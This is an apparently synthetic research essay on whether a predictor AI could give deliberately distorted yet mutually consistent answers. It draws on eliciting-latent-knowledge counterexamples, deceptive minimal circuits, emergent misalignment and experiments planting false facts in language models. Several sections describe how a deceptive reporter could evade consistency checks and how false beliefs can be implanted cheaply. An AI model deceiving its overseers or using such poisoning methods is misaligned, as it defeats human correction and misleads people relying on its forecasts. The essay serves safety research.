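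Suppose two separated suspects claim to have coloured Luxembourg, Belgium, France and Germany with three colours so that no neighbours match. The interrogator picks one of the six borders at random and asks each suspect for the colour of the country on a different side of it. A single suspect who heard both halves of the question could name two different colours every time, as long as nobody recorded the earlier replies. The separated suspects must each choose a colour without knowing which neighbour the other will be asked about. If both have memorised the same list of colours, at least two neighbours on it must match, because all four countries border one another and there are only three colours. A random border therefore exposes them with a probability of at least 1/6, and their chance of surviving 25 such questions is at most about 1%.

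A stateless predictor that answers the two halves in separate queries is in the same position as these suspects. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser prove in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that separated provers can establish the same claims as an oracle that must fix all its answers ahead of time. *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* explains why two provers are enough. One answers all the questions, and the verifier uses the other only to check that the first prover's answers don't depend on earlier questions.

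Separating the provers makes the verifier much more powerful. A single prover who adapts to the conversation can convince a fast verifier of true claims in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Fortnow and colleagues report that Babai, Fortnow and Lund later extended this result to all of NEXP, which most theorists believe is larger than PSPACE, by using two separated provers. The verifier can check an exponentially long proof while reading only a tiny part of it, because the protocol requires an encoding so redundant that a false proof must contain errors in many places. The tests for linear functions rely on similar redundancy.

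The theorems apply only to false claims that no fixed set of answers could support, so separate questioning doesn't expose every lie. In the map example, the suspects fail because the colouring they describe can't exist. If a map has several valid colourings and a predictor lies about which one somebody used, its answers about neighbouring countries will always fit together. Similarly, no computation refutes a forecast that gives an accident a probability of 0.08, and a complete set of coherent answers supports it. Separate questioning catches suspects who improvise or haven't settled the details, but two suspects who have thoroughly learned the same false story can pass.

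The method is therefore more promising for mathematics and computer programs, where a false claim has no valid proof. But even there, an honest predictor may not have enough computation to prove a true claim. Fortnow and colleagues point out that honest provers may have to find an exponentially long solution, which can be much harder than recognising one. A tester who treated every failure to prove a claim as a sign of deceit would also accuse honest predictors that couldn't find a proof.

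### What a goal adds to the work

A predictor that distorts its answers may need to know the honest answer, choose what to report instead, and compute the other answers consistent with that choice. One unit here means the computation needed for a typical honest answer.

Finding the honest answer takes one unit of computation, which an honest predictor also uses. A predictor that distorts its answer about the valve needs the honest answer to judge whether a distortion is worthwhile. If the accident probability is 0.05, the plant will stay open without a distortion. If it is 0.6, an answer of 0.08 might be too implausible to keep the plant open.

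Choosing what to report can take almost no computation or a great deal. A fixed rule, such as lowering the accident's log-odds by 0.63 whenever a plant's closure is at stake, adds little. A more flexible distorter would predict how the managers would respond to each of several possible answers. The Scientist AI predictor would already have learned in training to forecast the effects of its own answers, but the distorter would still have to run those forecasts. Comparing ten possible answers might take ten units of computation.

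The predictor may then need no further inference to produce the distorted answer, because it can tilt an answer about the accident itself using only the honest answer to that question. For a linked question, it needs at most three honest answers.

A predictor that distorts its answers needs roughly twice as much computation when it can't reuse its honest calculation. Suppose it averages over 50 explanations to answer a question, and its goal requires the visible explanations to support a false conclusion. It might need 50 explanations to work out the truth and another 50 to support the falsehood.

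| How the distorter works | Units per distorted answer |
|---|---|
| Gives a false answer that it learned in training | 1 |
| Tilts its honest answer about the accident | 1 |
| Tilts a linked answer, computing each part separately | 3 |
| Works out the truth, then reasons again from a false premise | 2 |
| Also compares ten possible answers first | 12 |

These figures are illustrative and apply only to the queries that the predictor distorts. If it distorts one answer in a thousand and doubles the work for each, its total computation rises by 0.1%. Recognising which queries matter could take more computation. If recognition took 2% of the work of an honest answer on every query, it would add twenty times as much work as the distortions. But it might add almost nothing if an honest predictor already has to work out what each question is about and who is asking.

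A tester may not be able to see the extra work, because a single pass through an ordinary neural network takes about the same time whatever the network calculates. The extra work is easier to notice in a system that writes out its intermediate statements, because the false account may need more of them.

Most of the computation can also be done in advance, during training. If the same distortion is useful for many queries, the network's parameters can store the false answer or a quick way of producing it. The predictor can then return 0.08 each time without first calculating 0.14. But if nothing in it still represents 0.14, it will return 0.08 even when the truth would serve the goal better, for instance to managers who are about to replace a safe plant with a more dangerous one.

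The predictor can avoid this mistake by keeping the honest account alongside the false one. This takes little extra storage when the two accounts are almost the same, as in the example of the valve's tilt.

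## Does training favour honesty, a small change or a second model of the world?

A distortion that takes little work to produce matters only if training leads to it. Different predictors can earn the same score on every question that anyone checks. One might answer honestly, another honestly apart from a small change, and another from a second, false model of the world. Which one training produces then depends on what else it favours, such as simplicity or speed.

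### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defences and chooses actions using a predictor of what the security camera will show. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still showed the diamond in place. A predictor that forecasts this video correctly has presumably represented the tampering somewhere, since the tampering is why the video looks normal. Eliciting latent knowledge here means getting the predictor to report the tampering.

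They start by adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in plain language. People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's calculations and uses it to report whether the diamond is still in the room. The human simulator works out what a person watching the forecast video would believe and reports that. The two agree whenever people can see what happened. If a theft leaves no visible trace, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

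A human simulator's answers are consistent because they all come from a single model, the one people use. Suppose a valve's sensor has failed and shows the valve as sound, and the predictor has detected the sensor's failure. A human simulator would give the fault probability that an engineer would infer from the sensor, and the accident probability that follows from it. If the engineer reasons well, these answers are coherent, so testing them for consistency would not reveal that the predictor had detected the failure.

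The simulator doesn't need a goal, so its errors aren't necessarily distortions. But a distorter might also get a complete false account from a model of what people believe, without having to invent one. A predictor that forecasts what people will do already needs such a model, and Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse it. The second model of the world would then take little extra storage, however large it was.

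In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem formally. They represent the training environment as a network of causes and effects that includes the system's answers and the evaluator who scores them. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to anticipate, then every system that performs optimally in all conditions gives the answers the evaluator would accept rather than the honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that gives the answers the evaluator would accept. They say these results also cover systems without goals, such as Scientist AI.

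The second result assumes that training favours no system over another if both perform optimally in the training conditions, so it doesn't rule out a method that favours honest systems for another reason, such as their speed. Friedl and colleagues also define an honest answer as the value the system considers most probable. In the original valve example, that value is "no accident" whether the accident has probability 0.14 or 0.08, so their definition doesn't cover a distortion that changes a probability but not which value is most probable.

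### Penalties on complexity and time

Since the scores can't separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would, such as one on complexity. The simulator has to contain the whole human model, whereas the translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's calculations. With a small predictor, the translator would probably be simpler.

The problem is that the predictor can grow while the human model stays the same size. A detailed example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, but people see only coarse totals and think in terms of larger objects that move around. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. Suppose this takes one bit per cell, and people's rules for how an object behaves take 10,000 bits. Translation is then simpler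 than people's rules if the object has 1,000 cells, but a hundred times more complex if it has a million.

They consider a penalty on computation time more promising. The simulator must reproduce a person's whole chain of inference to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. Looking things up can still be slow in a predictor with 10^13 variables, but reusing the predictor's work may save more time as the predictor grows. For the penalty to help, the training questions must be hard enough to slow the simulator down without being too hard for the translator. A question that requires breaking a code might be too hard for both.

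They also consider penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The simulator needs the forecast video, which comes last, whereas the translator could stop once the predictor had worked out where the diamond was. But what people will believe is sometimes settled before the truth is. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter penalised for using later results could answer "safe" at that point.

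These counterexamples show only that each penalty could fail. The three researchers reject a method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, because they want a method that succeeds however the predictor works internally. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. A penalty on time could fail their test and still favour honest reporters in most of the predictors that people actually train.

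### Penalties on inconsistency

A tester can also compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose a robber tries to take the diamond, and the vault stops the theft 1% of the time. A harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera so that the diamond appears safe. People notice the action but think the chance of tampering is still 1%.

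The diamond then looks safe in about half of the predictor's forecasts. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of all forecasts and a successful defence in 1%, and the two are independent. The human simulator answers from the video alone, and a person who saw the diamond in place would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so it reports each in about 25% of forecasts. If the two were independent, it would report both in about 6% of forecasts, but it does so in fewer than 1%, because either one is enough to explain the video. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, so the simulator's answers look suspicious only when compared across forecasts.

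A more elaborate simulator could detect such patterns and adjust its answers to remove them. This requires information about which way people's beliefs are wrong. Running the full predictor many times would provide it, but the simulator would then lose its speed advantage. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an intermediate model might be enough. If the human model has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor 10^12 N. If running time is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model take 1/500,000 as long as one run of the predictor.

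A reader of their report objected that a model twice the size of the human one would leave out most of what the predictor represents. When an action exploits something that only the predictor represents, the adjusted simulator fails the consistency check and the translator passes, so a heavy enough penalty for inconsistency ought to favour the translator. Defenders of the counterexample reply that the most suspicious patterns come from people's largest errors, which a slightly better model would probably catch. The adjusted simulator is then slightly less consistent than the translator but faster and simpler, so its total penalty can be lower.

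Which model training favours depends on how heavily it weights inconsistency relative to time. Suppose the translator scores 0.01 for inconsistency and 1 for time, and the adjusted simulator scores 0.03 and 0.2. The translator has the lower total only if inconsistency is weighted more than 40 times as heavily as time. Putting consistency first and using speed only to break ties would not reliably solve this, because the consistency checks rest on people's beliefs about which answers fit together. Some of those beliefs are wrong, and an honest translator will contradict the wrong ones. If that raised its inconsistency score to 0.04, above the simulator's 0.03, more weight on consistency would only increase the simulator's advantage.

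This case against consistency checks is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the intermediate model catches most of the errors that matter, which nobody has measured. Its defenders also say they aren't sure the counterexample would survive a check on which the translator always did best. A simulator has no advance information about which of exponentially many possible comparisons a tester will make, so staying consistent across all of them might take more work than honest translation. Christiano and colleagues still suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. The valve's repaired answers support this suspicion, but they don't show that training can find a coherent false account quickly.

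### What the prize entries added

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, then offered prizes for better methods. Its *ELK prize results* (2022) groups the 197 entries by the counterexamples that defeat them. Many entries proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI system with a task, on the theory that true answers are the most useful. A reporter could instead use its answers as a code, giving arbitrary replies to questions that people can't check. Consistency requirements make this harder, because the reporter can no longer choose each reply separately.

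Consistency checks don't help with facts that have no ties to anything else, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. A tester could avoid irrelevant questions like this, but when people can't rule out tampering, the observations may not settle whether it happened. Local patches can also escape the checks, because a forecast of a single event often has few links to other facts that are strong enough to expose a change.

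Another proposal is to test the reporter by intervening on the predictor. The tester makes the smallest internal change that flips one answer, reruns the later calculations, and checks whether the other answers change sensibly. A reporter could defeat this test by checking one fixed part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it detected a change there, it would treat the change as a coded description of the hypothetical and give the answers a person would expect. All its answers would then pass the consistency tests, although none of them came from the predictor's information about the diamond.

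Some entrants hoped that a reporter that learned honesty would stay honest. Direct translation may well be the simplest option for a weak predictor, and the reporter would then need only a small update each time the predictor improved. But a predictor might develop a new way of forecasting alongside its old one. Honest reporting would then require a second translator, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be simpler. The Alignment Research Center expects the resulting reporter to be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor happens to store them. This would be hard to detect with tests that mostly covered the older kind of knowledge.

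### Can the smallest circuit deceive?

The human simulator can be smaller than the honest reporter because it doesn't have to understand the predictor. But a predictor with a goal has to do everything an honest predictor does and also decide when to deviate. Christiano asked in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018) whether selecting strongly for little computation would therefore eliminate hidden goals. He considered boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, and used "daemon" to mean a system that predicts well only because doing so serves some goal of its own.

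His intuition was that such a system wastes gates. If part of the circuit works out whether to predict well, and during training it always concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could leave that part out and always predict well. Similarly, a predictor that calculates 0.14 for the accident and then works out whether to report 0.08 is larger than one that stops at 0.14. If the two score equally in training, the smallest circuit with that score is the honest one.

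A preference for simplicity doesn't have this effect, because a short program can run for a very long time. Hubinger (2019) points out in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that a short program might combine a powerful search with a simple goal, and perform well in training because that helped it reach the goal later. It would have to keep checking whether training was over, which takes time but adds little to its length. A penalty on time might therefore remove a predictor that a penalty on complexity would favour.

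Hubinger nevertheless argues that the smallest circuit can be deceptive. If a circuit has to handle a wide enough variety of tasks, the fastest approach may be to run its own training process, which learns how to solve each task as it arrives. That process is fast, but the models it finds don't have to be, so the penalty on the outer circuit doesn't apply to them. If the inner process produces a deceptive model for even one task, the smallest circuit for all the tasks behaves deceptively on that one.

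The proof depends mostly on the assumptions that the fastest solution learns and that its learning sometimes goes wrong. In the discussion of the post, one reader noted that the proof uses nothing specific to deception and would work for any other property. Another objected that the fastest circuit would have the learned solutions built in, for the same reason that Christiano's would have the "yes" built in. Hubinger replied that built-in solutions take up more space as the number of tasks grows, while a learning procedure does not. His example was finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where a general method such as gradient descent seems hard to beat. His reply is persuasive for very large collections of tasks, but it doesn't undermine Christiano's intuition for a single narrow task.

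Christiano later called Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question. He still had some hope for penalties on computation, because the trouble might come from the inner training process rather than the search for small circuits. If so, people who understood why the outer search was safe could reward predictions that came from inner searches of the same kind. He thought it was unclear whether this could work.

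Ordinary training applies no such penalty on computation, so a network can use a few spare operations to pursue a goal without being penalised. Christiano noted in his original post that almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity. The circuit argument is therefore better evidence about what designers could achieve with a strong penalty on computation than about what current training already does.

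### Narrow training that spreads

Experiments on finetuning (further training of an existing model on new data) give some direct evidence of whether training tends to produce a small change or a broad one. Finetuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For instance, models finetuned to write insecure code have given malicious replies to everyday remarks.

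In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to train a chat model to give bad medical advice without making it misaligned on other subjects. They finetuned it on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, then measured how often it gave such advice and how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned with only a sixth of the data bad, and with a smaller share than that it learned neither behaviour well. They succeeded by penalising the relative entropy between the original and finetuned models' answers on non-medical subjects.

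| Training | Bad medical advice | Misaligned general answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty for changes elsewhere | Up to 65% | 0% |

A narrow solution therefore exists. To find out why training doesn't reach it unaided, the researchers compared narrow and general versions of three kinds of finetuning. The simplest was a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The other two were LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added to the network, one of rank 1 and one of rank 32 (a higher rank allows more complex changes). All three acted on a single layer of the 48-layer model.

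They measured efficiency by scaling each learned change up or down and recording the loss on the training data. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change, and each narrow solution's loss remained higher even at its best scale. They measured stability by mixing in random noise at right angles to the learned change, and the narrow solution's performance fell faster. They then started from a narrow solution, removed the penalty and kept training on the bad medical advice. The steering vectors and the adapters all drifted back to the general solution.

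Some apparently narrow models contained a suppressed version of the general change. A model trained with a weaker penalty sometimes gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up what it had learned. Scaling had no such effect with a stronger penalty. A tester with access to a predictor's finetuned parameters could scale them up in the same way to see whether a distortion that seemed confined to one plant spread to others.

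Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions without a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule. None of the schedules clearly reduced broad misalignment at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their other runs, broad misalignment grew as the loss on the narrow data fell. This agrees with the earlier result, although they tried only a few families of schedules.

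### Why the broad change fits better

A general change fits purely medical data better than a narrow medical one, which seems odd. In discussing their results, Turner suggested that the narrow model needs a gate that first decides whether a question is medical, and that the gate's mistakes add a lot to the loss. The loss is logarithmic, so one confident failure can outweigh many small improvements.

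Suppose the general model gives every bad answer in the data a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.22. The narrow model gives 0.85 when its gate works, which is 95% of the time, and 0.01 when it fails. Its average probability is slightly higher, at about 0.81, but so is its average loss, at 0.38. Another participant doubted that a capable model would often fail to recognise a medical question. The reply was that the model only has to be unsure. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and a model that splits its probability between good and bad advice has a higher loss than one that always gives bad advice.

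A local patch, too, needs a gate to identify which questions fall inside its boundary. If the gate is unreliable, the predictor will sometimes give an honest answer where the patch requires a distorted one, and that answer may contradict its other answers. A shared shift that lowers the probability of every accident needs no gate. To the extent that these experiments carry over, they suggest that a trained distortion would tend to be broader than the predictor's goal required. People could then detect it more easily by counting accidents at other plants, though not necessarily by testing for consistency.

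The gate hypothesis remains untested. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about why narrow data generalises so broadly, and that measured misalignment shifts substantially when they score the same outputs with a different judge or threshold. Studies also disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents the effect. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) traces much of that disagreement to the evaluation, because the standard benchmark gives quite different results when its prompts are longer. The broad pattern has appeared in many models, but these problems make exact percentages such as 40% less reliable.

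### How far the finetuning results carry over

In the medical experiment, nothing in the basic training data rewarded good answers on other subjects, so training did not penalise the general solution for affecting those answers too. A predictor in training also has to answer a vast number of other questions accurately. Those questions might act like the penalty that Soligo and Turner added, and keep a patch narrow for as long as training continued. Their model drifted back to the general solution only after they removed that penalty.

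The dilution result complicates this. When bad medical advice made up about a twelfth of the data, the model hardly learned to give it. A distortion that affected one answer in a thousand would make up a far smaller share. Ordinary training data might therefore prevent the patch as well as a broad change. A saboteur could get round this by adding an explicit penalty, or perhaps by repeating the distorted examples. Soligo, Turner and colleagues also produced narrow models by training many times on very few examples, about four for the rank-1 adapter, although these models gave bad medical advice much less often.

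Bad advice may also spread for a reason that doesn't apply to probabilities. Human writing links many kinds of bad behaviour, so a chat model may already have an efficient representation of acting badly, which finetuning then strengthens. Understating the chance that a valve will fail is much more specific, and a network may have no general tendency that produces it. If it does have one, such as a tendency to play down risks, the medical results would be a better guide.

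The experiments also gave the models examples of the target behaviour. An accidental distorter would have to arise without such examples, and the consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues propose would not reward it for the effects of its distortions. The results are therefore better evidence of which form a distortion takes when training favours one than of how often training does so.

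A broad change doesn't have to be coherent either. A model can give bad advice about medicine, money and cars without its answers following from any single set of beliefs. These researchers scored each answer separately and didn't check whether the answers could all be true together. A distorter with a shared shift would need its answers to agree, so it would have to learn both a false belief and its consequences.

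## Can a trained network hold a false fact together with its consequences?

Researchers have planted false facts in language models through training, which tests whether a network can learn a false belief together with its consequences. They often do this to study how a model behaves when it is mistaken about its situation. They say a model believes a fact when it answers and acts as if the fact were true.

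### Changing one stored fact

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a network's parameters without retraining the network. Editors such as AlphaEdit treat part of the network as a lookup table. One layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, which turns an internal pattern k, representing a subject such as the musician Prince, into a pattern v that carries what the network has stored about him. The editor finds a small matrix Δ such that (W + Δ)k equals a new v. It also restricts Δ so that the patterns for a protected set of other facts give the same results as before.

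This calculation does not update the consequences of the edited fact. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues published RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks whether an edit also changes dependent facts and leaves other facts the same. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes it as the first systematic test of both. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the questions with an edit that gives Prince a different sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports AlphaEdit's scores on 100 separate edits to facts about well-known subjects.

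| Question after the edit | What it tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson? | Another name for the same person | 100% |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | A fact about the new sibling | 48% |
| Who is a sibling of the new person? | What the relation itself implies | 21% |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Prince under a description | 0% |
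| Who is Prince's mother? | A fact that should stay the same | 60% |

The edits always held when a question used another name for the subject, but never when it identified the subject by description. Some of the successes may also be simple copying. *PropMEND* (2025) found that in 31.9% of the benchmark's questions about consequences, the answer appears word for word in the edit.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness, along with considerable damage to other facts. On GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the five editors tested updated an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and disrupted 64.7% of those that should not have. A further comparison gave every editor the related facts as well as the main one. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion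 parameters, the existing editors then got between 54% and 63% of the logical consequences right, while a new editor that planned all the changes together got 72%.

An edit like this would make a poor distortion, because one extra question often exposes it and it disturbs answers unrelated to the goal. But these editors were built to alter one association at a time, so their failures show more about the limits of that technique than about what a network can hold.

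The benchmark also depends on a choice about which answers should change. It counts a change in Prince's mother as a mistake. But if the new sibling has different parents, then either the sibling's parents or Prince's must change, or the two can only be half-siblings or siblings by adoption. Logic doesn't determine which, just as it doesn't determine which repair to choose for the valve.

### Writing out a false world

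In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they compared ways of planting false facts. One of their false facts was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. That statement alone doesn't determine whether a year on Earth would have a different length or some mechanism would keep it the same. For each false fact, they therefore used a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true, with background, supporting reasons and some of the implications. The description specifies one of the many sets of consequences that would fit the fact.

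They planted 24 false facts, nearly always one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with 70 billion parameters. The facts came in four grades of plausibility. Some were events dated after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others were false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour. A third group contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. The last group, which they called egregious, contradicted basic knowledge and included a false law of gravity.

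They compared three methods:

- Prompting: another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- Surgical editing: AlphaEdit received the universe context broken up into single-sentence edits.
- Synthetic document finetuning: a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The researchers then finetuned the chat model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

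The documents averaged about 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so each fact took about 20 million tokens of false text. Generating that text cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and additional documents helped most with egregious facts.

A very small change to the parameters can hold a false belief, though training may take longer to find it. The standard version trained an adapter of rank 64. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible change of this type, worked much less well after one pass through the documents, but after ten passes it also implanted the facts strongly.

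However, the network didn't have to invent the false world, because another model had already turned the universe context into thousands of documents. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents and improved one quality at a time. Removing inconsistencies with the universe context strengthened belief substantially, as did stating its contents more directly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect. A predictor that came to distort its answers by accident would have no such documents to learn from.

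### How far the consequences reach

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training. Part of this is generality, or whether the model uses the fact when a question doesn't mention it. They tested generality in three ways. One of their implanted facts, for example, was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. The first test was a practical task, such as writing the code for a smart oven. The second was a question about a direct consequence, such as safety rules for commercial bakeries. The third was a rough calculation, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

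Prompting and synthetic document finetuning both did well on all three tests, though less well with egregiously false facts. Surgical editing failed all three. The finetuned model's false belief about gravity even affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The results for events after the training data ended are weaker evidence. In those cases the false version was that a surprising event, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, hadn't happened, and the unedited model already tended to give that answer.

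Some of the apparent reasoning may be recall. One false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices that fit the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology and neuroscience, the finetuned model answered yes, citing a brain-scanning study, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund's 23% improvement in accuracy. The model applied the false story to a new question, but this took little new reasoning because all three pieces of evidence came from the universe context.

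Variety in the training documents helps a network learn the consequences of a false fact. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as the others but did much worse on the indirect tests, which suggests that repetition can teach a network the false answer without teaching it what else would have to be true.

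Other researchers have had trouble getting models to use what they learn this way. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026), which describes work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports a common obstacle: a model could state the planted information when asked, but did not use it during a task. For example, documents saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrote TypeScript code. It helped to write documents saying that the rules require certain error-handling code when programmers rewrite TypeScript services, but the researchers had then supplied the consequence themselves. Similarly, the forum post *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* reports that a model readily accepted a planted claim that AI systems are moral persons, but that its behaviour in other contexts changed little.

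These failures matter to a tester because a predictor that states a false fact but doesn't apply it will contradict itself when asked a question that depends on the fact indirectly. The successes show that training on varied enough examples can prevent such contradictions.

### Where an implanted fact gives way

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether beliefs survive scrutiny. They told models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had models look for the errors in a passage based on the false story, and set up debates in which Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions that the false fact would cause. Models that had only received a persuasive prompt often abandoned the false belief. Most finetuned beliefs survived, except for some of the egregious ones, and the finetuned models often tried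 to persuade Claude 4 Sonnet with details from the universe context.

Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers finetuned Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and used several methods to extend that reasoning to as many as about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the false claim and the true one in at most 10% of its reasoning. In one case it wrote that people commonly advise baking at 350°F, compared this with 450°F, and chose 450°F. Across several families of models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the larger models held the false beliefs at least as strongly as the smaller ones.

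The inverse-cube law is the clearest case of a belief that training didn't fully integrate. The finetuned model used the law to solve physics problems, but when researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A tester could expose this contradiction with two independent queries. The law also contradicts almost everything a model has learned about the solar system, because under it the slightest disturbance would send a planet spiralling into the sun or off into space.

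How well a false fact took hold depended on how plausible it was to the original model. The probability that model gave the false version in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. A distorter that lowers a valve's fault probability from 0.2 to 0.164 requires a much smaller change than a new law of physics would, so this result suggests that a modest shift would be easier to implant. But the experiments planted facts as true and didn't try to teach a shifted probability.

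Inspecting the network's internal activity can reveal some falsehoods that questioning doesn't. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes, simple classifiers that read internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five false versions of earlier events. The model may still believe the falsehoods that a probe identifies, since the synthetic documents used to plant them may leave traces of their style.

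A distorter also has to keep the truth available, and one variation on the experiment comes closer to that situation. Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model on conversations that opened with a description of the false story, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. When they removed this opening, the model went back to the truth. Evidently, a network can be trained on a false account without losing the true one. They don't report how consistent the pretended answers were with one another.

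### Measuring the linked probabilities

A forum post, *What happens when you train models on false facts*, comes closer to testing coherence. Its author finetuned Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on three egregious false facts from earlier work: bad instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet, and arithmetic whose results depend on where one is. For each fact, the author wrote 20 statements that the fact would make more likely, and their negations, and used a probe to get a probability for each. For example, the discovery of a dwarf planet would make it more likely that schools had updated their science curricula.

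In a coherent model, the averages for these statements and for their negations would add up to 1. The last column gives their sum before and after finetuning.

| Model and fact | Planted fact | Consequences | Negations | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cakes | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.88 → 1.09 |
| 3B, planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 1.20 → 1.25 |
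| 3B, arithmetic | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 | 1.23 → 1.11 |
| 8B, cakes | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 | 0.87 → 0.80 |
| 8B, planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 | 0.97 → 0.88 |
| 8B, arithmetic | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 | 0.98 → 0.88 |

The consequences became more probable in all three cases in the smaller model, but only for arithmetic in the larger one. In the larger model, the probability of the baking fact rose by 0.38, while that of its consequences fell by 0.02. The author concludes that models maintain coherent belief structures, but the sums give limited support for this, since the larger model's ended up further from 1 in every case.

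This evidence is limited because each set has only 20 statements and a probe's reading isn't the probability a model would state when asked. Averages can also hide contradictions that cancel out. Nobody worked out how much the probability of each consequence should have changed. The dwarf planet's probability rose by only 0.09 in the larger model, so even a coherent update would have raised the probability of new school curricula by less than that.

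### One network for many false facts

If every false fact needs its own 40,000 documents, a distorter with many unrelated distortions needs a lot of training. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) shows that this training can be shared across facts. Its method, prompt-conditioned finetuning, trains one model on documents about many false facts. A tag before each document states its false fact, and the model learns to continue as if the fact were true. The researchers then put a false fact the model has never seen into the tag and ask about it.

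A response counted as belief only if it acted on the fact and didn't cite the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about unseen facts, the original Qwen3-8B did this at a rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. The variety of facts mattered more than the number of documents about each. In a smaller test with 40 facts, going from 100 documents per fact to 500 raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

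These runs used 100 documents per fact, so training on 100 facts took 10,000 documents, as many as the researchers used to implant a single fact in the ordinary way. Training on 10,000 facts took a million documents, enough for 100 ordinary implants. Once the model is trained, adding another false fact takes one sentence in the prompt. The model has learned a general procedure for answering from a supplied premise, which is much closer to a shared shift than to a memorised list of false answers.

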